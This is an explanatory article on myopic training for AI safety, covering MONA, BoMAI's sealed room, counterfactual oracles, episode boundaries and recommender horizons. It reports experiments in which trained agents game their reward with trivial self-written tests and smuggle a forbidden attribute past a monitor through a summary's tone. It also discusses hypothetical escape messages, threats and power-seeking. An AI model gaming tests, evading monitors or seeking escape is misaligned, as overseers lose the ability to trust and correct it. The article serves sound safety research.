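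The evaluator can set a stricter or a looser standard. Under the stricter one, she imagines finishing the task herself and approves an action only if it would help her do so. This is safe but limits the agent to plans she could carry out herself. Under the looser one, she estimates how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without watching what it does next. Farquhar and colleagues expect the looser standard to work better in many cases, because people can often recognise a good plan that they could not have devised or executed. They also warn that computing approval from simulated outcomes can reintroduce multi-step hacking.

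She may let the agent explain why its action is a good idea. This doesn't break the rule, but it gives the agent another chance to mislead her within the step.

Rohin Shah, the senior author, would relax the rule slightly for an agent that operates a computer. In the comments on Farquhar and colleagues' post, Shah recommended showing the evaluator each action's immediate result, such as the page that opens after a click. Shah thought this seemed safe and would prevent many silly errors. The method's designers therefore leave some room for judgment about where an action ends and its consequences begin.

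### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues make the safety argument precise with a causal influence diagram, which has a point for each action, state and reward, and an arrow wherever one directly affects another. An agent has a control incentive over a quantity if it could score higher by setting that quantity through its action. Tom Everitt and colleagues had earlier shown that, in a diagram with a single decision, this incentive exists exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the action, through the quantity, to a reward that counts in the objective.

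Call the current action a₁, the state it directly produces s₁, and the later states s₂, s₃ and so on up to sₙ. Under ordinary training, every reward in the episode counts, and chains such as

a₁ → s₁ → s₂ → … → sₙ → rₙ

connect the action to all of them. The agent therefore has a control incentive over every state and every reward from now to the end of the episode.

A MONA agent's action affects the same later states, but the only rewards that count are r₁ and A₁. The chains that reach them are

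a₁ → s₁ → r₁ and a₁ → s₁ → A₁

Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper states that when a MONA agent takes its current action, it has a control incentive over s₁, r₁ and A₁, but none over any later state or reward. The agent may know exactly how to prepare a reward hack for the next step, but preparing it would not improve its score for the current step.

A₁ stays on the list because the agent benefits from anything that raises its current approval, deserved or not. It can score higher by convincing a human rater that an action will turn out well, for example with a misleading report. But it can't gain from influencing the rater's future judgments, so trying to make the rater less vigilant next week brings no reward unless the individual steps also look good when the agent takes them.

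The proof is short because the diagram already contains the key assumption that no arrow runs from later states to A₁. If the evaluator waited to see s₂ before giving her approval, the diagram would contain the chain a₁ → s₁ → s₂ → A₁, and the agent would also have a control incentive over s₂. The theorem therefore applies to a real evaluation process only as far as that process matches the diagram.

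A reader of the post compared the set-up to an economic model in which each generation cares only about its own welfare. A generation can predict what the next one will do, but it places no value on the next one's success and may leave it in difficulties. Shah accepted the comparison and replied that the evaluator is supposed to keep the steps working towards a common plan, but that the steps could still conflict if her judgment were bad enough.

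Removing an incentive also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the actions that look best at each step might happen to lead to a reward hack. They consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for hacks, because a long plan that looks good but is secretly harmful is unlikely to arise by chance.

### An agent that writes its own tests

Two experiments with language models compared MONA with ordinary training. Both methods used the same rewards for each step. They differed only in whether the second step's reward also counted toward the first step.

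In the first experiment, an agent helped set the standard for judging its own work. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model received a simple programming problem in ordinary language and wrote ten tests for it, each consisting of an input and the output a correct program should give. It then wrote a program to solve the problem. A separate, fixed copy of the model scored each test for correctness and validity, but did not score how well the tests together covered the problem. The reward for the program depended mainly on the share of the agent's tests that it passed, with a small penalty for length.

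Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.1 for writing correct tests, whether they are thorough or trivial. Its programs then pass 70 per cent of the thorough tests, for a reward of 0.7, or all of the trivial ones, for a reward of 1. In ordinary training without discounting, the total is 0.8 for thorough tests and 1.1 for trivial ones, so training reinforces writing trivial tests. MONA uses only the 0.1 when it adjusts the test-writing step, so it reinforces neither kind over the other.

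Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with each method, varying the random seed, which determined the order of the problems and the sampling of the agent's text. The ordinary agents received high rewards in training but did badly on high-quality tests not used in training. The MONA agents received lower rewards in training but did better on those tests.

In the transcripts from 300 to 400 training steps, both kinds of agent wrote competent programs, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. For a problem about capitalising the first and last letter of every word in a text, it tested only single words and an empty text, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. By about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was cheating openly. When asked to sort a list of numbers, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then wrote a program that returned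 its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's built-in sorting function. Later, the ordinary agent's programs returned a fixed value.

The MONA agents also tried trivial tests during training, so a failure to discover the hack does not explain why they avoided it. However, the test-writing reward did not favour thorough tests, so the agents' reasonable tests presumably came from tendencies the model had before the experiment. A model with worse tendencies might need an evaluator who also rewards test coverage.

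The set-up was also artificial because the researchers had to tell Gemini to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions. Gemini was already so good at these problems that training would otherwise have had little to improve. They believe this instruction subtly affected what the agents explored and learned.

### Loan decisions that depend on nationality

In the second experiment, the agent could gain by getting forbidden information past a monitor. Gemini 1.5 Flash summarised the relevant facts of an invented loan application, then accepted or rejected the application using only that summary. A fixed copy of the model acted as the monitor and deducted up to 1 point if the summary mentioned or alluded to the applicant's nationality. The decision earned 1 point if it matched the label in the data and lost 1 point if it didn't.

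The researchers built the data so that nationality would be valuable. They labelled an application "accept" if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses and "reject" otherwise, then reversed a random 30 per cent of the labels. They then made every applicant labelled "accept" Welsh and every applicant labelled "reject" English. Cash flow therefore predicts the label correctly 70 per cent of the time, and nationality always does. An agent that uses only cash flow can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per decision, while one that knows the nationality can average 1.

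Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with five random seeds. Both kinds of agent almost completely avoided the monitor's penalties. The MONA agents scored about 0.4, roughly the best possible score without using nationality. The ordinary agents scored well above that, so information about nationality must have been reaching the second step. To confirm this, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application, keeping the correct label the same. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores hardly moved. The ordinary agents had learned to convey nationality through the overall tone of the summary, which the monitor did not penalise.

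MONA prevents this by giving the agent the same reward for its summary whether or not the summary helps the later decision. The agent therefore gains nothing at the first step by slipping in a hint.

In one run, the researchers reversed the sign of the monitor's score by mistake, so the agent gained points for mentioning nationality. The ordinary agent still left it out of the summary and conveyed it indirectly. The researchers suspect that Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rewarding the final decision can produce hidden signals in an earlier step, but weaker evidence that pressure from the monitor caused the agent to hide them.

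The researchers also checked whether the hack needed two coordinated steps. They gave the ordinary agent's summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and compared its decisions with the agent's. Early in training, the summaries worked by swaying almost any reader, which took little coordination. Later, the agent became better at interpreting its own hints, while the untrained copy did worse with them.

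The choice of evaluator would matter a great deal here. If approval came from a prediction market, traders might spot the hidden hint and bet that the loan decision would be correct. The evaluator would then approve the summary without knowing why the traders had bet that way.

Another experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating but always went back to competitive bidding, as the MONA agents did. Because ordinary training produced no stable hack for MONA to prevent, the comparison couldn't show any benefit from MONA. The two successful experiments had only two steps each, and the researchers chose both because a hack was available and easy to measure.

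### How large a step can be

MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. In the programming experiment, some agents wrote programs that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. In the end this did not earn them more reward, but only because such programs were long and the reward penalised length. A chatbot that agrees with a user's mistaken belief to please them is also hacking its reward in one step.

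Farquhar and colleagues argue that this is still progress, because single steps are easier to judge and usually less dangerous. One step gives an agent fewer ways to undermine the evaluation and fewer chances to lead the evaluator into unfamiliar situations where her judgment is poor. Designers can also limit the damage by choosing small steps.

The argument depends on the size of a step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step the largest unit of work that the evaluator can judge accurately. A step must also be too small, by a safe margin, for the agent to do unacceptable harm within it. A weak agent might be allowed quite long steps, but a strongly superhuman one could be limited to very short ones, and nobody knows in advance how short. If an agent can persuade an evaluator of almost anything in one message, there might be no safe step size.

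If steps are very small, such as a single click, the evaluator has an enormous number of decisions to judge. Shah suggested that an agent operating a computer might instead take about 100 such actions in each step.

Designers can also keep the steps small and let training look a few of them ahead. Training then adds up the rewards over a fixed number of steps and uses approval to account for anything later. Rewards within that limit get full or nearly full weight, and later rewards get none. A longer limit generally makes the agent more capable but also gives it more room for multi-step hacks. This pattern has exceptions. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to choose a path worth 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead chooses a path worth −91.

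One reader of their post asked whether a computer-using agent trained this way would learn to impress its evaluators without getting anything done. Shah thought this was unlikely for a fairly weak agent. An evaluator might carelessly approve a click on a restaurant's menu when the agent was supposed to book a table, but she would then see the history and approve going back. The agent would be inefficient but still useful. This reply depends on the evaluator recognising her mistakes afterwards, which becomes less likely as the agent's abilities overtake hers.

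### Whether developers have adopted it

In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the AI systems of the time, because it usually achieves less measured reward than ordinary training and they thought people could still detect and correct reward hacking before it did catastrophic harm. They developed it for future systems whose strategies people might be unable to evaluate. But they thought it could be used earlier if a developer cannot tolerate even rare disguised failures and does not trust a monitor to catch them all. Based on their loan experiment, they also warned more generally against ordinary training over many steps when the reward includes a monitor's score, unless the developer is willing to accept hidden reasoning.

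The need for such methods is still disputed. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that when an agent is rewarded for completing tasks and penalised by an imperfect monitor, more training can make it less safe by making it better at evading the monitor. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a more encouraging report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

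No developer appears to have announced that it trains a released model with MONA. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, by Shah and Farquhar (2026), reviews nearly two years of work by their safety team at Google DeepMind, so it is the most likely place for such an announcement. It describes several safety measures that the team has helped put into Google's products, but presents MONA only as an alternative strategy that the team explores. The team has also studied when developers can train on a model's written reasoning without making it harder to read. That work addresses a danger similar to the one in the loan experiment, but it does not require one-step training.

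Shah said in the discussion of the original post that the core team had moved on to other projects and hoped others would continue the work. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) made a small start in a simple grid world, replacing perfect approval with approval that a model had learned from examples. The best agent trained this way never hacked its reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under perfect approval. Heath used very short training runs and cautions that an agent has little opportunity to hack its reward if it fails at almost everything.

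## Ending the agent's concern at a strict episode boundary

Under MONA, training credits an action only with its own reward, or with the rewards of a few more steps, and relies on an evaluator for any further foresight. A strict episode boundary instead lets the agent plan a whole task itself, because training counts every reward up to the end of the episode and none after it. The agent may give up reward now to get more ten minutes later in the same episode, but it has no reason to give up any for the sake of the next episode.

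### What a fixed end allows

A strict episode boundary is attractive because the agent can find plans that no evaluator would have thought of, as long as they produce results before the episode ends. Its designers don't have to list or recognise the long-term schemes they fear. If the agent's score becomes final at five o'clock, controlling a power station at six is worth nothing to it, however easily it could take control.

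A fixed end also keeps the agent's plans consistent. Suppose an agent always considers only the next three rewards. At step 1 it plans for rewards 1 to 3. At step 2 it plans for rewards 2 to 4, and the addition of reward 4 may lead it to undo what it prepared at step 1. If the episode instead ends after step 10, the agent considers all the remaining rewards up to the tenth at every step, so it has no such reason to abandon its plan.

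A strict boundary can cause problems at the last step. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which an agent can stay where it is and keep earning reward, or leave for a better reward and earn nothing afterward. With a fixed end, the best policy is to stay until the final step and then leave. An agent that looks at least two steps ahead at every point never leaves. An agent with a strict boundary therefore has no reason to keep things in good order for whoever comes next, unless somebody checks their condition before the episode ends.

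The boundary excludes only rewards that depend on what actually happens after the episode ends. As with a zero discount factor, a supervisor can still base a reward on a forecast of the distant future.

### A sealed room with one door

The most fully worked-out design of this kind is BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), from Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019). BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step it displays text on a screen, and the operator enters a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The computer has no connection to the outside, and no information can leave the room while its only door is shut.

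The operator can leave by pressing a button, which ends the episode before the door opens. If an episode has 100 steps and the operator presses the button after step 60, the computer immediately records a reward of 0 for each of the remaining 40 steps. If nobody presses the button, the episode ends at a time limit. The next episode begins only when an operator starts it, and the door then locks again.

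Cohen and colleagues sketch a design that seals the operator in a glass box inside two concrete boxes, with a near-vacuum around the glass and another between the concrete walls. The operator types by interrupting laser beams. If the pressure in either vacuum rises, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the installation. They also consider whether someone outside could track the operator's movements by the neutrinos a human body blocks, and conclude that a body blocks far too few. They think a nation or a large company could afford to build the installation.

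BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't act there until the episode is over. By then all of BoMAI's rewards for the episode are fixed. In terms of the causal diagrams used for MONA, no path runs from BoMAI's action through the outside world to a reward that counts, so BoMAI has no control incentive over the outside world. An agent that maximizes its total reward over an unlimited future might do best by seizing power and setting its own reward to the maximum, but BoMAI could gain that power only after the rewards it cares about were fixed.

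The operator is there to judge BoMAI's work, not as a safety measure. An automatic scorer could do this for simple tasks, but Cohen and colleagues also want BoMAI to be able to attempt tasks that a person has to judge, such as writing a research proposal or an argument.

### What Cohen and colleagues prove

BoMAI considers a huge collection of world-models, which are programs that predict the observation and reward that will follow each action. It gives each model a starting probability and updates it as evidence comes in. At the start of an episode, BoMAI selects the most probable model and uses it to plan the actions predicted to bring the most reward before the episode ends.

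In some episodes a second person, the mentor, chooses the actions instead of BoMAI. BoMAI hands over with a probability proportional to how much it expects to learn by doing so, capped at 1. Because it starts with finite uncertainty, it has only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of calling the mentor falls towards zero. Cohen and colleagues prove that BoMAI eventually does at least as well as the mentor in expected reward per episode. They expect it to do much better, since no human learns everything that could be learned from human observations.

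This proof assumes that the possibilities BoMAI considers include both the true world and the way the mentor actually chooses actions. One way to meet this assumption is to include every computable possibility, but then BoMAI would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives to it, which no real computer could do.

The safety proof is harder because BoMAI acts on its beliefs, and it might come to believe something false about where its reward comes from. Its rewards are stored in computer memory, which somebody could alter after the door opens. In one world-model, the reward is whatever the operator gives, while in another it is whatever a certain memory cell ends up holding. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both models fit the evidence equally well. But an agent that plans with the second model might try to trick the operator into starting something outside that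 will later change the cell.

Cohen and colleagues try to rule out the second kind of model by limiting memory. They divide each world-model's computation into two phases. During an episode, when the model predicts rewards, it can use only ℓ memory cells. Between episodes, it has unlimited memory but can't output rewards. A model in which the reward depends on tampering has to compute what the operator will do outside before it outputs the reward, so it has to do this within the ℓ cells. The true model can treat the outside world as frozen during an episode and update it afterwards.

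The starting probability of each model is then proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. With β = ½, each extra cell halves the probability. The first version left a possible gap, because a program can also store information in its internal states. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) also count these states as memory, adding one cell each time the number of states doubles.

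Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if the reward it predicts doesn't depend on outside events caused by actions in the same episode. Their proof that BoMAI ends up with benign models uses two results and an assumption. First, the models it selects eventually become arbitrarily accurate about the consequences of the actions it actually takes. Second, as β approaches 0, the probability that the selected models eventually use no more memory than the true model approaches 1. Third, they assume that every sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. A selected model that is accurate enough and uses no more memory than the true one must therefore be benign.

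The argument depends most on the third part, and the evidence for it is thin. Cohen and colleagues looked at successful neural networks for ten standard reinforcement learning tasks, using the width of each network's widest hidden layer as a stand-in for memory. Tasks with two or three state variables needed 8 to 20 units, and the two tasks with 24 variables needed 400 and 1,600. This suggests that larger environments take more memory. But the assumption concerns the extra memory needed to add outside events to an accurate model of the room, which nobody has measured. Cohen and colleagues present the figures only as a sign that people could test the assumption.

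The result is also asymptotic, so it holds only after some unspecified number of episodes. For the earlier period, the paper argues informally that BoMAI will quickly learn that its rewards stop when the door opens, particularly if the mentor demonstrates it. BoMAI should learn this long before it knows enough about the outside world, which it never sees directly, to make elaborate plans there. This argument is plausible, but it isn't part of the proof.

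### What the room does not prevent

BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, so its answers will be correct only as far as the operator can tell correct answers from merely convincing ones. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable, because people can experiment with an unambitious system that misleads them. An operator who discovered a flaw in one proposal could ask in the next episode for the best argument against a new one, and so become a better judge.

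Two variants aim at correct answers more directly. One puts two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, and makes both lose if the door opens early. The other rewards BoMAI for improving the operator's forecasts. At the end of an episode, the operator states how likely some event is, and BoMAI's objective is the logarithmic score this forecast will get. The event may happen long after the episode, so BoMAI has to predict the outcome from a log of past events. Its prediction method treats future log entries as independent of its own actions, so BoMAI expects no gain from trying to change the outcome.

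BoMAI could also threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. It doesn't care about the outside world, so it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. Cohen and colleagues reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat any threat by doing nothing after leaving. That would work, but an operator who does nothing also can't use BoMAI's answer, and anyone who does use it has to be confident that acting on it won't carry out the threat.

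### Why an oracle needs the same boundary

The counterfactual oracle gets no reward when people read its answer. This removes its reason to manipulate them only if it ignores later episodes, as a reader of the proposal pointed out to Armstrong. An oracle that cares about later episodes could answer every question with K, a message that persuades whoever reads it to release the oracle. No matter how often answers are erased, someone eventually reads K, and the oracle then gets the maximum reward.

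Suppose that after an erasure an honest answer scores 1 and K scores 0, and that erasures happen one time in a hundred. Over 1,000 questions, an honest oracle collects about 10 points. An oracle that answers K is almost certain to get out within the first few questions, and if it then gives itself 1 point for every remaining question, it collects nearly 1,000. An oracle that counts its total score therefore has a strong incentive to answer K. An oracle that counts only the current question expects 0.01 points from honesty and 0 from K, so it answers honestly.

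Armstrong replied that the reward is episodic and the episode ends before anyone reads the answer. The reader then asked whether this simply assumed that the AI would cooperate. Armstrong answered that designers give the oracle its reward function, so in theory they can build it to care about only a single episode, and they can train it episode by episode if it needs training.

The boundary doesn't remove the danger of similar oracles cooperating. As another participant pointed out, an earlier oracle may already have escaped by sending K, and it could free the current oracle before the episode ends. The hoped-for reward would then arrive within that episode.

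Designers can write the episode boundary into the calculations of a system that plans explicitly, such as BoMAI. A neural network instead learns its behaviour through many updates, so the boundary takes effect only if those updates conform to it.

### Two meanings of "episode"

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) distinguishes the intuitive episode from the incentivised episode. The intuitive episode is a natural-looking unit with a reward at the end, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. The incentivised episode is the period over which training actively pushes a model to optimise. An action's consequences beyond this period do not directly affect the updates the model receives.

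Training that runs from 1 January to 1 July can't have an incentivised episode longer than six months, because no update could have responded to anything later. The incentivised episode may be much shorter, but it isn't necessarily the day or game that the designers call an episode. In Carlsmith's example, an agent chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent. If training teaches it to give the points away, the incentivised episode is longer than a day.

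Language models are a more practical case. They learn by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the usual architecture, the computation at one position also feeds into predictions at later positions. As Carlsmith understands it, training therefore rewards a model for using some of its computation at one position to prepare for later tokens. If each token were treated as an episode, this incentive would extend past the episode boundary.

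Administrative habits can also extend an episode. If a developer sometimes corrects old rewards, a model that cares about its reward for a piece of work has a reason to make sure nobody ever edits the number in the database. That could mean holding on to power indefinitely. BoMAI's designers faced a similar problem with the memory cell.

Carlsmith admits that the definition is hard to apply in some cases. An employer might reward a model immediately for actions that seem likely to raise profits in ten years. If the employer judges well, the model may get the most reward by really pursuing those distant profits. Carlsmith still describes this goal as extending beyond the episode, because the training updates don't depend on the profits that actually result. A reader of Carlsmith's account suggested defining an episode by everything through which an action affects its reward, which would give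 the episode limits in space as well as time. BoMAI's room fits this definition well.

### Learning algorithms that favour later success

In a discussion under Wei Dai's post on counterfactual oracles, a commenter called Ofer proposed a simple algorithm that looks episodic but isn't. After each episode, the algorithm checks only whether the model achieved its goal in that episode. If the model succeeded, the algorithm leaves it alone. If it failed, the algorithm replaces all of its parameters with random numbers.

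Suppose one model succeeds 90 per cent of the time, so its chance of surviving 20 episodes is about 12 per cent. Another model uses part of its first episode to make the later ones easier. It succeeds 80 per cent of the time in the first episode and 99 per cent of the time in each later one, so its chance of surviving 20 episodes is about 66 per cent. If the algorithm runs for long enough, it will tend to end up with models like the second one, which give up some success now for more later.

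Dai asked whether gradient descent would behave differently, since each update comes from the loss in a single episode and should push the model away from anything that makes that loss worse. Ofer agreed that it would. He suggested telling the two kinds of algorithm apart by asking whether a parameter is more likely to survive training if it causes behaviour that helps in future episodes.

Paul Christiano said he wouldn't call Ofer's algorithm episodic, because it optimises total performance and essentially ignores the boundaries between episodes. Dai said this had not been obvious, and asked how to tell whether an algorithm is episodic without running it. Christiano knew of no mechanical test. He said one has to ask whether the algorithm would be more likely to produce a policy that seeks rewards in future episodes, and then look for a mechanism. He added that most algorithms in use are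 known to converge, at least roughly, on optimising the reward within each episode.

The safety researcher Evan Hubinger distinguished two causes of far-sightedness. If developers choose between models by their performance across episodes, far-sightedness results from what they select for. If they use an ordinary algorithm and get a far-sighted model anyway, it results from how the trained model generalises.

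Carlsmith explains why simple policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely when they lead to more reward, tend to stay within the boundary. They update the model towards actions that do better in its current episode, not towards earlier behaviour that gave it a good episode to start from. But he was unsure whether this holds in the example of the daily choice. An agent that inherits 10 points gets an unusually good reward even if it gives points away again, so training might reinforce giving points away merely because the day went well.

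If the agent chooses at random, with equal probability, its average reward is 5.5. Giving the points away earns 10 on a day that began with a gift and 0 otherwise, which is 4.5 above the average or 5.5 below it. Taking a point earns 11 or 1, which is 5.5 above or 4.5 below. If today's choice is independent of yesterday's, both choices are equally likely to fall on a day that began with a gift, so taking earns 1 point more on average. If generous days tend to follow generous days, giving falls on those days more often and can look better than it is.

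### Cooperation with a discount factor of zero

The experiments in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) show both the usual result and the exceptions. The paper calls the incentive for a behaviour *absent* if the behaviour would not improve the learner's performance, and *hidden* if it would but the learner acts as if it would not. When an agent's actions can affect later episodes, the incentive to influence those episodes is present, and safety depends on keeping it hidden.

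A test of this used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. At each step, defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating, but cooperating adds a full point to the next reward.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

An agent that always defects averages −0.5 per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The discount factor was zero, so a properly myopic agent should defect. Agents trained with a standard policy-gradient method almost always defected.

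Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which tunes learning algorithms by training many agents at once. At regular intervals, it ranks the agents, overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. Each agent still had a discount factor of zero, and the ranking used only the reward at the last step of each interval. Yet with large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Shorter intervals also made cooperation more common, because the copying had more chances to shape the population.

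One reason is that the ranking reflects effects that individual updates leave out. A learner that cooperated earlier in the interval has a better reward at the end, so the algorithm is more likely to copy that learner. Carlsmith describes an exaggerated version of this mechanism, in which developers train 1,000 agents on 100 games of StarCraft each and keep whichever does best in the last game. If an agent could improve its last game by sacrificing earlier ones, this selection would favour that agent.

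The longer time span can't explain why cooperation also appeared when the interval was a single step. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that always cooperate and so earn 0. If one of them switches to defecting, it earns 0.5, and the algorithm replaces another learner with a copy of it. At the next step the copy earns 0.5, but the original earns −0.5 because it defected on the previous step. The algorithm then replaces the original defector with the copy, leaving the three cooperators in place. One step later both defectors earn −0.5, and the algorithm starts to replace them with cooperators. The algorithm therefore favours learners whose present behaviour goes with past cooperation, even though it never looks ahead.

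To separate these explanations, Krueger and colleagues tried two other algorithms. The first replaced the copying with a policy-gradient method that adjusted the learners to maximise their total reward over each interval. Agents then cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step, as expected if only the longer time span mattered.

The second was Q-learning with a discount factor of zero and no population. It keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action and usually picks the action with the higher average, but one time in ten it picks at random. If the agent were equally likely to have cooperated or defected before each choice, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating. But an agent that usually cooperates mostly receives the reward for cooperating after cooperation, which is 0. When it starts defecting, the first defection earns 0.5, but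 each one in a row after that earns −0.5. The average for defecting soon drops below the average for cooperating, and the agent goes back to cooperating.

In 10 of 30 runs, the agents settled into this pattern and cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time. They showed no sign of abandoning it in longer runs of 50,000 steps. To get this result, the researchers had to make the first state a cooperative one and give the agent an artificial memory of a bad defection. Without these conditions, the agents always learned to defect. So the experiment shows that a zero discount factor doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but not that such failures are common.

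Prediction tasks can have the same weakness. In another test, a learner had to predict two random quantities that each averaged zero, so the best prediction for both was zero. But if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for one, the other became perfectly predictable at the next step. Predicting 0.5 adds 0.25 to the current squared error, so learners trained in the ordinary way avoided it. Population-based training sometimes led learners to accept the extra error.

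### Separating a learner from its own influence

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, in which they ran several copies of the environment and moved each learner to a different copy after every step. The benefit of cooperating went to the next learner, so a learner that cooperated fell in the ranking. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly its normal level in both tests and prevented it entirely in the Q-learning runs. The main exception was a population of ten learners with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

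The same reasoning limits Ofer's worry that evolutionary algorithms would also favour success in later episodes. If a whole population shares one environment, models that sacrifice current performance for later episodes gain no advantage, because the other models benefit equally. Ofer later withdrew the argument for this reason. Population-based training produced cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma because each learner had its own copy of the environment and benefited from its own past actions.

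Swapping worked less well in a simulated news service. A small neural network recommended one of ten types of article to one of ten types of user. Showing a user an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw became more likely to return. The network could therefore become more accurate by learning about its users or by making them easier to predict. In 20 trials with populations of 20 networks, Krueger and colleagues compared ordinary training with a version that copied the most accurate networks every ten steps.

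Copying made the networks accurate sooner, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the mix of users shifted more quickly. In most cases a single type of user came to dominate after a few hundred steps. Among networks with less than 60 per cent accuracy, copying caused less change than ordinary training, so the effect seems to occur only when the learner is fairly capable. Context swapping didn't noticeably reduce the changes. The researchers think it was unsuitable here because the copies of the environment diverged, so a recommendation that suited one no longer suited another. They had also built the influence on users into the simulation, so the results show how much selection increases that influence, but give little evidence of how strongly real news services change their readers.

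### How long a recommender's episode should be

Training that keeps strictly to the episode boundary can still reward influence that raises total reward before the boundary. Carroll and colleagues give an example in which a recommender can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. The first recommendation of conspiracy material earns a reward of −100 because Bob hates it, but it changes his views, and each later one earns 100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, so the recommender has an incentive to influence Bob only if the episode lasts at least three steps.

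A shorter horizon isn't always better. A recommender that looks only one step ahead shows clickbait because it gets an immediate click, even though it makes people trust the service less. A recommender that looks further ahead may avoid clickbait, which is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. But a longer horizon might also let a recommender discover how to make people addicted, which takes longer to produce results. In another example constructed by Carroll and colleagues, influence becomes possible with a horizon of two steps, is worthwhile for the agent with horizons from 6 to 15, and stops being worthwhile at 16. Designers who tested only horizons of 4 and 20 steps would miss the problem.

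### How retraining can make a greedy recommender far-sighted

Carroll and colleagues also warn that it is often hard to tell whether a system is myopic. Repeatedly retraining a recommender on its own results can make it far-sighted, even if no one gives it a longer horizon.

A video service could predict how much time a user will spend on the service over the following month if shown each possible video, then show the video with the highest prediction. The service learns to make these predictions from its own records. Its choice is greedy, with a discount factor of zero, even though the quantity it predicts covers a month.

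A new user who sees the news watches for 2 hours that month and then loses interest. If the service shows a mild conspiracy video instead, the user watches almost nothing at first but becomes curious. A curious user can then watch 1 hour of news, or move on to a stronger conspiracy video and become a devoted viewer, who watches for 10 hours. The current version shows everyone the news, except in a few random experiments.

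| Choice | Hours recorded under the first version | Hours recorded under the second version |
|---|---|---|
| News to a new user | 2 | 2 |
| Mild conspiracy to a new user | 1 | 10 |
| News to a curious user | 1 | 1 |
| Strong conspiracy to a curious user | 10 | 10 |

After the first round of retraining, the service still shows new users the news, because the news has a 2 and the mild video has a 1. But it now shows curious users the stronger video. In the new records, a mild video therefore leads to 10 hours, because the user becomes curious and then sees the stronger video. After the second round, the service shows new users the mild video and carries out the whole two-step plan, although it still only picks the video with the highest number.

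Reinforcement learning researchers call this procedure policy iteration. In a finite problem with accurate estimates for every choice, it finds the best long-term policy for the quantity it measures. The incentivised episode lasts a month because the training numbers depend on a month of consequences, even if the engineers think of each recommendation as an episode.

The service could drift in the same direction even if it trained only on immediate clicks. If its owners test several versions and keep the one that retains the most users, they create an outer loop of selection, like the copying in population-based training. Carlsmith expects such loops to exert much weaker pressure than gradient descent, since they involve far fewer and cruder choices. He thinks researchers also create this pressure when they try out learning algorithms and keep the ones that work, though too little to matter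 much.

Retraining can also preserve past influence. If developers learn Bob's preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist and train a system to satisfy them, the system's best policy is to keep him that way. Asking him again every few months may not help, because he will sincerely ask for more of the same. One training run still shapes the data for the next, even if each run has a strict boundary.

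Agents that do practical work can affect later runs more directly. A coding agent may leave notes in a shared folder, and an assistant may save memories that it reads in its next conversation. If training gives each run a fresh copy of the files and erases the agent's memory, the agent has no incentive to prepare for later runs. If the files persist, it has that incentive, and developers have to rely on the learning algorithm not to teach the agent to act on it. Krueger and colleagues' results suggest testing the whole training process for this behavior, including any step in which people or programs choose which version of the agent to keep.

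## The case that the limits cost much and protect little

A training process can respect every limit described so far and still not be worth using. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued this in 2020 about myopic training, in which each action is reinforced only by the reward for that action. He held that scoring actions on their predicted results makes reinforcement learning much harder, and that nobody had identified a clear gain in safety to justify the added difficulty. Farquhar and colleagues cite this criticism in their paper on MONA and thank Ngo for conversations about how myopia can fail. The fullest reply came from Rohin Shah, who debated the question with Ngo years before becoming the MONA paper's senior author.

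### Predicting results instead of watching them

Suppose an agent sends an email for its owner. In ordinary reinforcement learning, Ngo says, the supervisor can give a reward of 0 and wait. When the reply shows whether the email worked, she rewards or penalises that later step, and training passes the credit back to the email. In myopic training, she has to decide immediately whether the email was good. Likewise, she has to judge a speech from the draft and a business idea from the pitch.

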